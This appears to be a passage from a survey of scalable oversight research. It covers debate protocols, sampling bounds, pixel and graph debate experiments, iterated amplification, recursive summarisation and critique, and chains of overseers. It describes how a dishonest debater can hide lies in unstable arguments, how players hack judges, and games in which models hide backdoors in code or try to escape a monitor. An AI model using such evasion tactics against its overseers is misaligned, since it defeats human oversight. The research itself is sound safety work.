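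Now suppose Alice claims only 50 of the 99 papers. One false claim would overturn her majority, and Bob has only a one in 50 chance of finding it if he checks one of the 50 at random. The sensitivity is 50, and Bob has to check all 50 papers to be certain.

Suppose next that whether each paper is correct depends on another vote among 99 pieces of evidence, and whether each piece of evidence is correct depends on a third vote among 99 claims. The three levels end in 99³ = 970,299 claims. If Alice has a two-thirds majority at every level, Bob's chance of picking a false claim three times in a row is at least 1/4³ = 1/64. The table compares this with other kinds of argument.

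| What the conclusion needs at each level | Sensitivity | Final claims at depth three | Runs for one expected catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| A majority of 99, with 66 asserted | About 4 | 970,299 | 64 |
| A majority of 99, with 50 asserted | 50 | 970,299 | 125,000 |
| All of 10 steps | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Both of 2 halves | 2 | 8 | 8 |

Sampling saves a lot of work in the first row and none in the last two. A mathematical proof usually needs all of its steps, so if Bob cannot see where the error is, he may as well check everything. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests having the debaters write mathematical claims in a language that a computer can check, such as Lean, and reserving debate for claims that rest on many pieces of imperfect evidence.

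Each run misses a lie with a probability of up to 63/64, so the lie can escape all 64 runs up to about 37% of the time. After 439 runs the chance of a miss is at most one in a thousand, and after 878 it is at most one in a million. The number of runs needed grows with the logarithm of the desired reliability. Li and colleagues want the chance of error to shrink as the length of the question, n, grows, so they need a number of runs proportional to ρᵈ log n, where d is the depth.

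Alice can win every run by being honest, so a single loss proves that she lied. Honesty is therefore her best strategy on each individual question, whatever Bob does. Bob can follow the sampling rule without knowing anything about Alice's strategy, and the rule works even if she has far more computing power than he does. These guarantees are stronger than those of prover-estimator debate.

These results depend on a judge who never makes a mistake about the final claims. If the judge wrongly rejected one true claim in 20, an honest Alice would lose about 22 of the 439 runs, so a single loss would no longer prove that she was dishonest. The repetition also matters for experiments. If researchers hold one three-round debate per question and Bob cannot locate the flaws, he may catch as few as one false answer in 64. The usual measure of accuracy would then show no apparent effect, even though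 the protocol was working as the theorem predicts.

### Why no protocol can do much better

Li and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound. If the sensitivity is at least ρ at every split in a tree of depth d, any protocol that gives the right answer with high probability needs a number of judgements at least proportional to ρᵈ. In the example, where ρᵈ is 64, a protocol needs at least 52 judgements to be right 90% of the time.

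The proof supposes that a checker looks at only a few final claims. When ρᵈ is large, some set of final claims would overturn the conclusion if they were all false, but the checker will probably look at none of them. If so, it sees the same answers whether the conclusion is true or false. The proof also assumes that the final claims are all different questions, because otherwise one judgement could settle several of them.

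The bound limits the total number of judgements, counting both those that Bob predicts for himself and those that the judge makes. Doubly-efficient debate could settle the same tree with a single human judgement, but only after the debaters had worked through all 970,299 final claims.

It also assumes that human judgement is a black box, so the checker can only ask questions and get answers. Shamir's single-debater result achieves much more by using the code of the judge's procedure, but Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could read human judgement this way. They do allow for weaker kinds of knowledge about the judge. For example, if a judge's answers to some questions reliably constrained the answers to others, a protocol might need fewer questions.

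### Doing without the second debater

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, ask whether the second debater is necessary. They object that the requirements of debate may not be realistic: two systems with equal abilities, the right incentives for both, and at least one that tells the truth. In their protocols, a single AI system, the prover, has to convince the judge.

Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2025 that no such protocol can work for every computation that relies on a black box. If the result depends on every one of many unpredictable answers from the black box, the judge has to check them all. Chen and colleagues therefore assume that the computation is robust, meaning its result stays the same if a small fraction of the answers are wrong. For example, a vote of 66 to 33 has the same winner even if 16 of the winning side's votes should have gone to the other side,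 while one such error would reverse a vote of 50 to 49.

Suppose a computation uses a million human judgements, and its result survives errors in up to 1% of them. The prover first lists every question with its predicted answer and sends the judge a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list, so that it cannot change the list later. It then proves, by a standard cryptographic method, that these answers lead to the result it claims. The judge then checks 200 entries at random. If more than 1% of the answers are false, the judge has less than a 14% chance of finding none of them, and can lower that chance by repeating the procedure. A list of a billion judgements would need the same 200 checks and no more rounds.

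In a second setting, the black box follows a polynomial formula of limited degree, so the judge needs only one check. Such a formula can represent a database, but nobody has one for human judgement.

Robustness and stability are closely related. Li and colleagues point out that a computation that survives errors in a fraction ε of its answers has a sensitivity of at most about 1/ε. A single system with some spot checks may therefore be enough for many of the tasks on which debate can overcome obfuscation. The main difference is that Chen and colleagues' method requires an exact description of the whole computation in advance, while debaters can break a claim down as they go. Chen and colleagues list as an open problem the case in which the judge does not know how to do the task, which is the case that matters most for supervising very capable systems.

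### Tests with language models

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) describe the first full implementation of prover-estimator debate with language models. They trained two copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model, as Alice and Bob, using questions from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test with passages of several thousand words. Larger commercial models replaced the human judge. They updated Bob after every batch of debates to make his probabilities match the judge's verdicts, and Alice after every fifth batch to earn her more points.

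The training failed. Alice learned to exploit Bob's weaknesses, or the two settled into exchanges that carried no information. Guan and Hou conclude that ordinary training may not find an honest equilibrium even when one exists in theory, and they argue that model size does not fully explain the result.

That is hard to establish with models this small. Even before training, Bob sometimes failed to give a valid probability, and some of his apparently perfect scores came from such failures. The task adds to the difficulty, because Guan and Hou chose questions they expected any competent reader of the passage to answer easily, and nobody knows how many levels of sub-claims such a question needs. They handled the stability requirement by asking the judge several times about each final claim and taking a majority vote. This reduces random errors in the judge's answers, but it does not make Alice's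 conclusion less dependent on a single sub-claim. If her decompositions were unstable, the theory does not guarantee that honest answers would win.

The other protocols seem to have had no comparable test. Li and colleagues' paper is entirely theoretical, and Chen and colleagues propose experiments as a next step, including a study of which realistic tasks are robust enough. Irving wrote in 2025 that scalable oversight experiments since the original paper had been too underpowered to detect obfuscated arguments, and that he hoped to build datasets to test for them. Barnes wanted experiments to test whether a protocol gets the right answer very reliably, not whether it beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin.

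To tell these protocols apart, researchers would need a task whose depth and stability are known and whose flaws the debaters cannot easily find. If the debaters can find the flaw, ordinary recursive debate works as well as any of its successors. If the task is only one level deep, a random spot check works just as well. If the depth is unknown, a failure may only mean that the debate stopped too early.

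Stability matters because a dishonest Alice can choose how to split her claim. In ordinary recursive debate she would choose an argument of the 50-of-99 kind, which gives Bob little chance of catching her. Under Li and colleagues' rules she would lose at once with that argument, so she would have to offer something closer to 66 of 99. An experiment could look for this change, but only if the researchers can calculate the sensitivity of each argument she might offer. They would also need some true claims that have no stable argument, because the theory predicts that both prover-estimator debate and its successor will reject those.

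## Small games with exact answers: hidden pixels and graph comparison

If a game is small enough for a computer to play perfectly or almost perfectly, researchers can rule out weak debaters as the reason a test shows no improvement. The first debate experiment used such a game.

### The 2018 pixel game

Irving and colleagues tested debate on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. Two computer players saw the whole image, while the judge, a small neural network, saw only the pixels they revealed. One player argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. They took turns revealing one pixel at a time until the judge had four or six, and the judge then chose the digit that looked more likely of the two. The players could not lie about a pixel, but they could choose misleading ones. They picked each move by simulating 10,000 continuations of the game.

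The researchers had trained the judge on randomly chosen pixels. Given six random pixels, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. After a six-pixel debate, the honest player won 88.9% of the time. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. The liar could try all nine false digits on each image and needed only one to succeed, so these win rates are more impressive than they would be with a single false digit.

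Much of the gain came from making the liar name a false digit before the first move. Without this rule, the liar won if the judge chose any wrong digit, and the honest player's win rate fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

The experiment compared debate only with random pixels. It had no consultancy condition, in which one player would choose all the pixels, so it could not show how much the opponent contributed. It also could not show the effect of extra turns, because going from four turns to six gave the judge two more pixels.

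### Facts without claims

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, analysed a general version of this game. The answer depends on hidden facts, and each debater reveals one per round. The judge updates correctly on each fact but ignores why a debater chose it. If the answer depends on no more facts than there are rounds, the honest debater can reveal them all and the judge answers correctly. With one more fact than rounds, the judge's error can be as large as possible.

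Suppose the question is whether an odd number of ten switches are on. After nine rounds the honest debater has shown the judge nine switches, and the answer still depends on the last one. The judge's confidence therefore stays at 50% for nine rounds and reaches 100% in the tenth.

This task has no depth, because no debater replies to anything and the judge could ask a single speaker to show all ten switches. A deep task would produce the same curve, so a late jump in accuracy may mean only that the judge needed more facts.

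A debate gets its depth from claims that the debaters can dispute. Irving and colleagues also played an informal game in which people argued over whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. Each debater could reveal only one pixel but could say anything. In their example, Alice says that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye. Bob calls it a blade of grass, and Alice replies that grass would leave green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. They continue until they disagree about one pixel, which Alice reveals. Irving and colleagues found lying extremely difficult in this game, though they ran no formal test. Kovařík and Carey also think that high-level claims, and rules that hold debaters to them, are probably critical to debate's success, but their own model includes neither.

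### The pixel game with perfect players

In August 2026, researchers published a re-run of the pixel experiment that added consultancy. They divided each image into 36 cells, and the judge saw four of them. In consultancy, one player named a class, such as "7" or "shirt", and revealed the four cells that best supported it. In two-turn debate, the proposer named a class and revealed two cells, and the opponent then revealed two more. In four-turn debate, they took turns revealing one cell at a time.

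The researchers used MNIST, a similar set of clothing images called FashionMNIST, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. They also made a "whitened" version of each, with the simplest statistical differences between classes removed. As in 2018, they trained a judge on random cells and then froze it. The computer checked every line of play against this judge, so the players made no mistakes. For two-turn debate, this meant checking more than 350,000 lines per image.

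The table gives proposer accuracy as a percentage. For the "averaged judge", the proposer names the class that the judge rates most likely on average over all 58,905 ways of showing four cells.

| Images | Averaged judge | Consultancy | Debate, 2 turns | Debate, 4 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 93.53 | 90.44 | 95.25 | 95.30 |
| MNIST, whitened | 94.73 | 71.95 | 93.00 | 93.32 |
| FashionMNIST | 79.41 | 72.59 | 79.50 | 79.61 |
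| FashionMNIST, whitened | 72.50 | 50.62 | 73.30 | 73.56 |
| CIFAR-10 | 49.09 | 40.86 | 47.84 | 47.83 |
| CIFAR-10, whitened | 44.35 | 31.53 | 40.34 | 40.33 |

Debate beat consultancy by 4.8 to 22.9 points. But its results ranged from 4.0 points below to 1.8 points above those of the averaged judge, which needs neither an opponent nor any skill in choosing cells.

The researchers then weakened the players by making them choose at random among their best few moves, or their best few hundred. At the weakest setting, the players chose cells entirely at random, and both protocols gave the same results as the averaged judge. As the consultant grew stronger, its proposals got worse, by 3.1 points on MNIST and by up to 22.8 points on the whitened images. Debate stayed roughly level, and even at the best setting for equally strong players, it beat the averaged judge by at most 2.9 points.

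A strong consultant was evidently finding rare sets of four cells that fooled the judge, a simple case of judge hacking. The opponent prevented this by choosing two of the cells. The researchers therefore describe the opponent as a regulariser, something that keeps a system from exploiting quirks in its training signal. They doubt that the mechanism from complexity theory contributed.

Perfect play also rules out weak debaters as the reason proposer accuracy barely changed between two and four turns, differing by at most about 0.3 points. Judge accuracy was 0.4 to 2.9 points higher with four turns on all six sets of images, perhaps because the proposer could respond to the opponent's first cell. However, the judge saw four cells in both formats. The longer debate split the same amount of evidence into smaller turns, whereas in the theory each extra turn adds a new statement.

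### Training the judge

A judge trained on random cells treats four cells picked by a liar as if they were random. The judge in the theorems has limited computing power but otherwise follows the best procedure for the game. If debate beats consultancy only when the judge hasn't been trained on the games, the opposing debater may only be making up for the judge's mistakes. The researchers therefore trained new judges on the games. At each step, the players chose cells to suit the current judge, and the judge then learned from the result and the true label.

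Irving and colleagues had rejected training the judge in 2018 because it requires the right answers, which real supervisors won't have. Both positions are reasonable. A frozen judge is closer to a real supervisor who meets unfamiliar arguments, while a trained judge shows whether the structure of debate itself helps.

With trained judges, the advantage over consultancy disappeared. The next table gives proposer accuracy when the judge could see which class the proposer had named. The ranges cover three scoring rules. Under one, the opponent only attacks. Under the other two, it must also name a class, either near the start or after all the cells are visible. In the "shuffled" rows, the judge saw cells chosen in the same way but did not know which player had revealed each one.

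| Protocol | MNIST | FashionMNIST, whitened |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 94.4 | 75.5 |
| Debate, 2 turns | 93.4–94.1 | 75.4–76.2 |
| Debate, 2 turns, shuffled | 93.3–94.1 | 74.3–75.9 |
| Debate, 4 turns | 88.3–88.9 | 65.5–67.5 |
| Debate, 4 turns, shuffled | 87.6–88.1 | 66.0–67.8 |

The judges learned to accept almost every proposal. The proposals were still mostly right, because the judges had also learned to score a claim lower when the revealed cells showed it was false. Knowing who had revealed each cell made almost no difference.

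This knowledge mattered more when the judge could not see the proposer's claim. On MNIST, under the rule where the opponent only attacks, it raised judge accuracy from 87.0% to 92.3% with two turns and from 73.7% to 85.2% with four. But the judge may simply have used it to work out which digit the proposer had named. Consultancy still did better, at 95.8%.

Four-turn debate did clearly worse than two-turn debate, and the researchers found no clear explanation. The players' limited search may be part of the reason. Checking every line of play was too slow while the judge kept changing, so the players examined only 1,296 lines per image, or 0.37% of the possible lines in two-turn debate and 0.09% in four-turn debate. When the players could search every line against the frozen judge, four turns did about as well as two. The drop is therefore poor evidence that longer debates do worse when the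 debaters play well.

Training also exposed two design mistakes that larger experiments could repeat. The first was letting the opponent name the proposer's class near the start. Both players often named the same class, and neither gained anything by revealing useful cells. The accuracy of the judge that couldn't see the claims fell to about 58% on MNIST, slightly below the frozen judge's accuracy with random cells. Making the opponent name its class last largely fixed this. The second mistake was training a judge only to say whether the proposer was right. With most of these judges, proposer accuracy fell to about 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes, even though the judge's training score kept improving.

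### Missing evidence and missing computation

The judge in the pixel game is limited by evidence, because it sees only four cells, while the judge in the theorems is limited by computation. In the formula with three blocks of variables, for instance, the judge can read the whole formula but cannot try every setting of the variables.

This difference affects how much arguments can help the judge. A judge with unlimited computing power who is shown four cells could work out every possible argument about them, so hearing the arguments would add nothing. A judge with limited computing power can gain a great deal from hearing them, because the debaters have already done the search. The researchers make this point and suggest that arguments may help debate more on tasks limited by computation.

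The re-run is therefore good evidence that the opponent acted as a regulariser in this game, but weak evidence about the complexity mechanism, because the players made no claims beyond naming a class and could not narrow a dispute. The re-run was also limited by its judges, which were small networks that may have been unable to learn a subtle rule for reading chosen evidence, and by its very small budget of cells, half of which the opponent used up.

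The averaged judge was also an unusually strong baseline, because random parts of an image usually favour the true class, whereas random lines from a book would rarely answer a specific question about it.

Four cells could have carried much more information. When a helper chose the cells that best supported the answer of a classifier trained on full images, the frozen judge reached 96.8% on whitened FashionMNIST. Every protocol scored more than 20 points lower. But this helper was designed to cooperate, and no theorem implies that competing players should do as well.

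The researchers did try a very simple kind of argument. Players attached a one-bit symbol to each cell, and the judge could learn what the symbols meant, but four bits are far too few to say, for example, that a green patch is a cat's eye. The symbols changed judge accuracy by about one point or less, and players mostly used them to repeat the proposer's claim, which the judge could already see.

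Images can support deep debates if the players can make claims. Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about how many of an image's 1,024 pixels are bright. They could halve the disputed area ten times, as in the prime-counting game, and then reveal a single pixel. The pixel experiments did not include the claims this requires.

### Comparing graphs

*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) tested several protocols on graph isomorphism, a problem whose theory is well understood. A graph is a set of points, some of them joined by lines. Two graphs are isomorphic if their points can be paired up so that the lines match. Two graphs of ten points have about 3.6 million possible pairings, but a judge can check any one by looking at 45 pairs of points. A correct pairing is therefore a certificate that proves in one step that the graphs are isomorphic.

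Proving that two graphs are not isomorphic is harder, because every pairing has to fail, and nobody knows a short certificate that works for all graphs. A classic method from the 1980s uses interaction instead:

1. The judge secretly picks one of the two graphs and shuffles the labels on its points.
2. The judge shows the result to a prover and asks which graph it came from.
3. They repeat this until the judge is satisfied.

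If the graphs are not isomorphic, the prover can always tell which one was shuffled. If they are isomorphic, the shuffled graph could have come from either one, so the prover has to guess. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million.

The method depends on the judge's secret random choice. Hammond and Adam-Day explain that a judge who makes no random choices, or who allows no chance of accepting a false claim, can verify only problems in NP.

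But the interaction needs only one round, because the judge could ask all 20 questions at once and get all the answers in the next message. Debate is even simpler here. If Alice says the graphs are different, Bob can refute her by giving a pairing, and if he can't, she wins. Two turns are enough for graphs of any size, so this task could not show a benefit from longer debates.

Hammond and Adam-Day compared four protocols on 10,000 pairs of graphs with 7 to 11 points. In the first, a prover sent the judge a single message. In the second, two provers debated. In the third, the judge questioned one prover, and in the fourth, it questioned two provers that could not communicate with each other. All the players were neural networks that learned by trial and error.

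The researchers could control the judge's ability precisely by setting the number of layers in the relevant part of its network. Each layer compares points by looking one step further along the lines. The judge had two such layers and the prover had five, so the prover could detect some differences between graphs that the judge could not.

Only the judge that questioned a single prover improved, and it became nearly perfect. It could pick a random point in one graph and ask the prover for the matching point in the other. If the prover keeps finding good matches, the graphs are probably isomorphic. Across judge networks of different sizes, questioning helped most when the judge could not solve the task alone but could learn to use the prover.

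The failure of the other protocols is weak evidence about their power, because the experiment compared how easily networks found a good strategy. In theory, debate can settle as many problems as questioning a single prover. But in the experiment the players could only refer to particular points in the graphs, so a debater could not give a whole pairing in one message. The single-message protocol gave the judge no chance to ask about a point, and Hammond and Adam-Day think the questioning method was harder to learn with two provers.

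### Checking code with a trained judge

Their second task has no exact solution, but it shows how training can change the ranking of protocols. The judge had to decide whether a Python program met a written specification. For each of 4,877 programming problems, the researchers took two correct solutions and had a language model put a subtle bug into one of them. The typical bug changed seven characters. GPT-4o was the prover and the smaller GPT-4o-mini was the judge. The researchers trained both models over eight rounds, each time on the conversations in which the models had succeeded.

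Every protocol beat a judge trained to work alone. Questioning one or two provers gave the largest gains, about 11%. The researchers also ran each problem ten times and counted the problems the judge got wrong every time. Questioning two provers did best on this worst-case measure.

Debate did less well, partly because of the training method. The debate judge began by rejecting too many programs. Since it learned only from its correct verdicts, most of which were rejections, training strengthened this bias. Hammond and Adam-Day then replaced the judge's verdict with the true label in some training examples, starting at 80% and falling to none. Debate then did particularly well on the worst-case measure, and the judge working alone became much more accurate. Anyone who had compared them using only the first method would have blamed debate for a problem with the training.

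### A small game in which an opponent helps

An opponent can make a measurable difference even in a small game. *Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001) describes a listener who wants to know whether education has improved in most of five cities: Bangkok, Manila, Cairo, Brussels and Mexico City. The speakers know the facts and cannot lie, but the listener has time to hear about only two cities. There are 32 possible combinations of facts, few enough to work out the best rule for each format.

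| Format | Mistakes in 32 cases |
|---|---|
| One speaker, whom the listener believes after any two favourable cities | 10 |
| One speaker, best rule | 4 |
| Two speakers at the same time, best rule | 5 |
| One speaker, then a reply, best rule | 3 |
| One speaker names three cities, then the opponent may refute one | 0 |

The best rule for a single speaker accepts two favourable cities only if they come from the same group, either Bangkok and Manila or the other three. A speaker with three favourable cities can always succeed, because two of them must be in the same group. A speaker with only two succeeds in four of the ten possible cases.

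In this game, giving the listener a better rule for judging a single speaker removes six mistakes, while adding an opponent's reply removes only one more. This supports training the judge before comparing protocols, because a poor rule can hide the difference between them. The last format removes every mistake by letting the speaker make a claim about more cities than the listener can check, and the opponent then needs to show only one false part of it.

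Because the solution is exact, the gain from a reply cannot be due to luck or weak players. But it depends on the listener using the best rule for replies, which is an arbitrary list of which city answers which. Glazer and Rubinstein doubt that people would use it. A more natural rule would require the opponent to answer a Far Eastern city with another Far Eastern city, and any other city with one from outside the Far East. With that rule the listener makes seven mistakes, three more than with the best rule for a single speaker.

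## Experiments that use recursion

The players in the pixel and graph games could not split a claim into smaller ones. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) tested iterated amplification, a training method built on such splits. Christiano and Amodei were also two of the three people who proposed debate that year.

### Iterated amplification

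A person who cannot answer a hard question alone splits it into easier ones, gives those to copies of a model and combines the answers. The model then learns to give the combined answer by itself, which makes its copies more useful for the next, harder question. There is no opponent or judge, so what counts as a good answer depends entirely on how the person splits the questions and combines the answers.

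Four processes run at the same time:

1. The expert takes a question, asks the model several subquestions in turn, and works out an answer. The researchers record every decision.
2. A second model learns from these records to imitate the expert.
3. The imitator answers many more questions, again with the main model's help.
4. The main model learns to give the imitator's answers directly, without asking any subquestions.

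At first the main model answers at random, so the expert succeeds only on questions that need no help. Once the model has learned to answer those, the expert can use it to answer slightly harder ones, and so on. Each pass adds one level of splitting. The finished model answers in one step, possibly by a quite different method.

In the experiments, a short hand-written program replaced the expert. It could look up single facts about a large object, such as a network, and its answers were always correct. The model had to supply everything else. The table lists the five tasks and how many times the researchers called the program.

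| Task | Question | How the program splits it | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where is an item after k identical shuffles? | Do half the shuffles, then the other half | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable defined from two others? | Find the values of those two | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | What is the total over all six-bit strings that fit a pattern? | Set the first free bit to 0, then to 1, and add the totals | 10,000 |
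| Shortest path | How far is one point in a network from another? | Find the first point on the route and ask how far is left | 24,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the group containing this point? | Find a point closer to the label and ask about that | 20,000 |

In the first task, there are up to 64 items, and the program can look up where one shuffle sends any of them. To find where an item ends up after 45 shuffles, the program asks the model where the item is after 22, then asks where another 22 would take it from there, and looks up the last shuffle itself. Each question about 22 shuffles splits the same way into two about 11, then 5, then 2, with an extra lookup whenever the number is odd. The program can do two shuffles alone. The numbers 45, 22, 11, 5 and 2 make five levels of questions, and any starting number from 32 to 63 also gives five. The proof that debate reaches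 PSPACE uses the same halving.

Christiano and colleagues compared amplification with ordinary supervised learning, where the model trains on the right answers. Supervised learning needed tens of millions of examples. With amplification, the model learned all five tasks from thousands or tens of thousands of calls to the program, without being given the right answer to any full question. Amplification needed about twice as much computation per question as supervised learning and, at worst, modestly more training steps.

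They also plotted accuracy on the shuffling task by level. At each level, the program with its helpers was slightly less accurate than the model alone was at the level below, because it needed several right answers from the model. For example, if the model answers 99% of questions about 22 shuffles correctly and its errors are independent, it will get two in a row right about 98% of the time.

The program needed recursion because it could look up only one shuffle at a time. But a debate about the same question could take just two turns, as in the circuit example. Alice would list the item's position after each of the 45 shuffles, and Bob would point to a wrong entry for the judge to look up.

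The experiment also left out two of the difficulties that arise in debate. The helpers made mistakes but had no reason to mislead, and the researchers already knew a good way to split every question. They acknowledged that the experiment therefore could not show whether people can split interesting real-world questions.

### Summarising books from summaries

Three years later, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI tried recursion on natural language. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), they trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise whole books, most of them novels. A program cut each book into about 200 passages, and the model summarised each one. It then summarised groups of 10 to 13 summaries, then groups of up to eight of the resulting summaries, until one summary covered the whole book. This usually took three levels above the passages.

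The model learned from summaries that people wrote and from their comparisons of pairs of its own summaries. The researchers tested it with the 40 most popular books of 2020 on the website Goodreads. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's on a scale from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and over 15% scored 5, but on average they were much worse than the human ones. Some of the model's summaries were odd, including one of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* that never mentioned his presidency.

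The recursion saved labour, but the task did not require it. Reading a book took over 12 hours and writing a summary took another hour, more than 50 times as long as judging one step of the tree. That was too slow for training but feasible for a test on 40 books, so the researchers could check the final summaries directly.

During training, people rated each summary only against the text directly below it, which at most levels was a set of other summaries, so errors could pass upwards unnoticed. In *Pride and Prejudice*, a character asks for the heroine's hand for a dance, but the model wrote that he had asked for "her hand in marriage". A rater who saw only that summary would have had no reason to object when the next one repeated the mistake. Whole-book summaries scored lower than the summaries at any single step, which Wu and colleagues attribute to errors accumulating from one level to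 the next.

They did not measure accuracy against the book at each level. The closest evidence comes from a test in which another model answered questions about a book using only the summaries. Its answers overlapped more with the reference answers when it read the summaries one level below the top (a score of 21.0) than when it read the final summary (18.5). Some loss is unavoidable, though, because the final summary is much shorter.

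Training at the higher levels did not help either. A model trained only on the first group of passages and the summary that combines them did about as well as one trained on the whole tree, possibly because poor lower-level summaries made the higher-level ones harder to judge. Raters agreed with each other less often when the text they worked from was less coherent.

A debate would have let a debater go back down the tree to the original text. If Alice claims that there was a proposal of marriage, Bob can quote the passage about the dance, which ends the dispute in two turns. Wu and colleagues considered letting raters consult the original text and thought this might have reduced the accumulation of errors, but their models could not read enough text at once.

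Other disputes about a novel would be harder to settle with one quotation. Wu and colleagues give the example of resentment that builds through small details across many chapters. Each detail is too minor to appear in a chapter summary, so the theme is lost at the first level. A debate about whether the theme exists might need several exchanges, because the debaters could dispute each detail. The fixed tree of summaries was therefore least suited to claims like this one, which might have needed the deepest debates.

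Researchers did not know in 2021 which tasks people can usefully split, and *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) still describes this as an open problem. It also warns that splitting a task can fail when the parts lose their context, as happened with the dance.

### People judging critiques of critiques

In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), Wen, Lou and colleagues tested whether it is easier to judge a critique than to write one, and whether judging a critique of a critique is easier still. They gave 32 graduates multiple-choice questions from Chinese examinations, 64 for each of five tasks.

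Two people answer a question independently. A critic reads both answers with their reasoning and gives a new answer. After two critics have done this, a second-order critic reads the answers and the critiques and gives another answer. A third-order critic reads all of this plus two second-order critiques. Nobody has to take a side, and a critic may reject everything that came before.

Each third-order critique builds on six earlier pieces of work, so it takes about as much effort as seven separate answers. To allow for this, the researchers also took majority votes among enough answers or lower-order critiques to match that effort. The table shows percentage accuracy on the two tasks with third-order critiques.

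| Stage | Mathematics, one person | Mathematics, vote at equal effort | English, one person | English, vote at equal effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 66.3 | 85.9 | 49.1 | 57.0 |
| Critique | 82.5 | 88.3 | 58.1 | 63.3 |
| Second-order critique | 90.6 | 91.2 | 60.9 | 63.0 |
| Third-order critique | 93.8 | 93.8 | 67.2 | 67.2 |

Accuracy rose at every stage, and the third-order critics did better than any of the votes. They were also more confident than the people who answered first and, on the English questions, about four minutes faster. But the improvement from the second order to the third was two questions out of 64 in mathematics and four in English. Much of the rise in the mathematics scores also came from using more people, since a vote among seven plain answers already reached 85.9%. On the three tasks that stopped at the second order, second-order critiques scored 0 to 2.6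 points higher than a vote among first-order critiques that took the same effort.

The researchers then had people judge answers and critiques written by two sizes of the language model Qwen2.5, on harder questions that the models answered better than the participants did.

| Task and model | Person alone | After AI answers | After AI critiques | After second-order AI critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
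| Mathematics, smaller model | 43.8 | 53.1 | 56.3 | 54.7 |
| Mathematics, larger model | 43.8 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 65.6 |
| English, smaller model | 34.4 | 59.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 |
| English, larger model | 34.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 | 71.9 |

Most of the gain came from reading the AI's answers. The last step lowered accuracy in three of the four cases, and the step before it lowered accuracy in the fourth. Wen and colleagues stress that people usually did better than the AI whose work they were reviewing, which is the more relevant comparison for oversight. That advantage was at most 8.6 points when people read first-order critiques and at most 3.9 points when they read second-order ones.

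Models judging other models gained little or nothing from extra levels of critique. As a first-order critic shown one right and one wrong answer, Qwen2.5-14B gave the right answer 55.5% of the time. As a third-order critic shown one right and one wrong critique, it was right 52.3% of the time. Critics this weak would probably gain little from extra levels on any task.

Wen and colleagues measured accuracy by depth, but their tasks did not require depth. Each question had a known answer that a capable reader could reach directly, and each critic saw the whole question again. In the prime-counting debate, every exchange halves the range in dispute, whereas the third-order critic in Wen and colleagues' study still has to answer the original question, with more opinions to draw on. A rise in accuracy therefore shows that people can use earlier reviews well, but not that they can settle a question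 whose answer depends on further disputed claims.

### Chains of overseers

Recursion can also apply to the overseers themselves. In nested oversight, a trusted model supervises a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted supervisor of a stronger one still. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often such a chain would hold. They had models of different abilities play four games in which one side tries to defeat oversight and the other tries to prevent it:

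- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify the one player who is secretly eliminating them.
- In Debate, a judge who cannot see the source text decides between two models after three rounds.
- In Backdoor Code, one model hides a flaw in a program and another inspects it.
- In Wargames, an AI at a fictional company tries to escape, a monitor tries to stop it, and a third model narrates what happens.

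They measured skill with Elo ratings, the chess system in which a player rated 400 points higher should win about ten times for every loss. Each model had a rating for general ability, based on the public ranking Chatbot Arena, and separate ratings for its two roles in each game. They fitted lines showing how skill in each role changes with general ability, then used these lines to calculate how often a chain would succeed in overseeing a model 400 points above the first overseer in general ability.

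| Game | Estimated success of the whole chain |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Debate's lead is misleading because its 51.7% is barely better than guessing. A judge who picks at random is right half the time, whereas random players almost never win the other games.

With more links in the chain, each overseer faces an opponent closer to its own level, but oversight has to succeed at every link. If each of four links succeeds 85% of the time, the whole chain succeeds about 52% of the time. Engels and colleagues found that longer chains are better when the game favours the overseer at equal ability, and that a single link is best when it favours the opponent. For Backdoor Code, two links were best over a range of ability gaps.

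These links are different models rather than levels within a question. A chain of ten overseers could supervise work that each can check in one step, while a single overseer might need ten rounds to settle one deep claim. If one overseer in a chain fails, an untrustworthy model may supervise the next, whereas the judge in an ideal debate only has to get the last claim right. Iterated amplification combines the two kinds of nesting, since each improved model helps train its successor on questions one level deeper.

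The study gives no evidence about whether longer debates help, because all its debates had three rounds. The models also played only single steps, so the researchers calculated success for chains of different lengths by multiplying the estimated success rates of the steps, rather than measuring it directly. They point out that real steps may depend on each other, which could make the chain's errors either worse or milder.

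### Critiques of critiques in proof training

The largest use of critiques of critiques has been in training models to write mathematical proofs. Li and colleagues call this method a debate-like protocol. DeepSeek wanted a model whose reasoning was correct as well as its final answers, so it trained a second model, the verifier, to grade proofs. The verifier lists a proof's problems and gives it a score of 0, ½ or 1. Mathematicians had scored a set of proofs in the same way, and the verifier earned more reward the closer its scores were to theirs.

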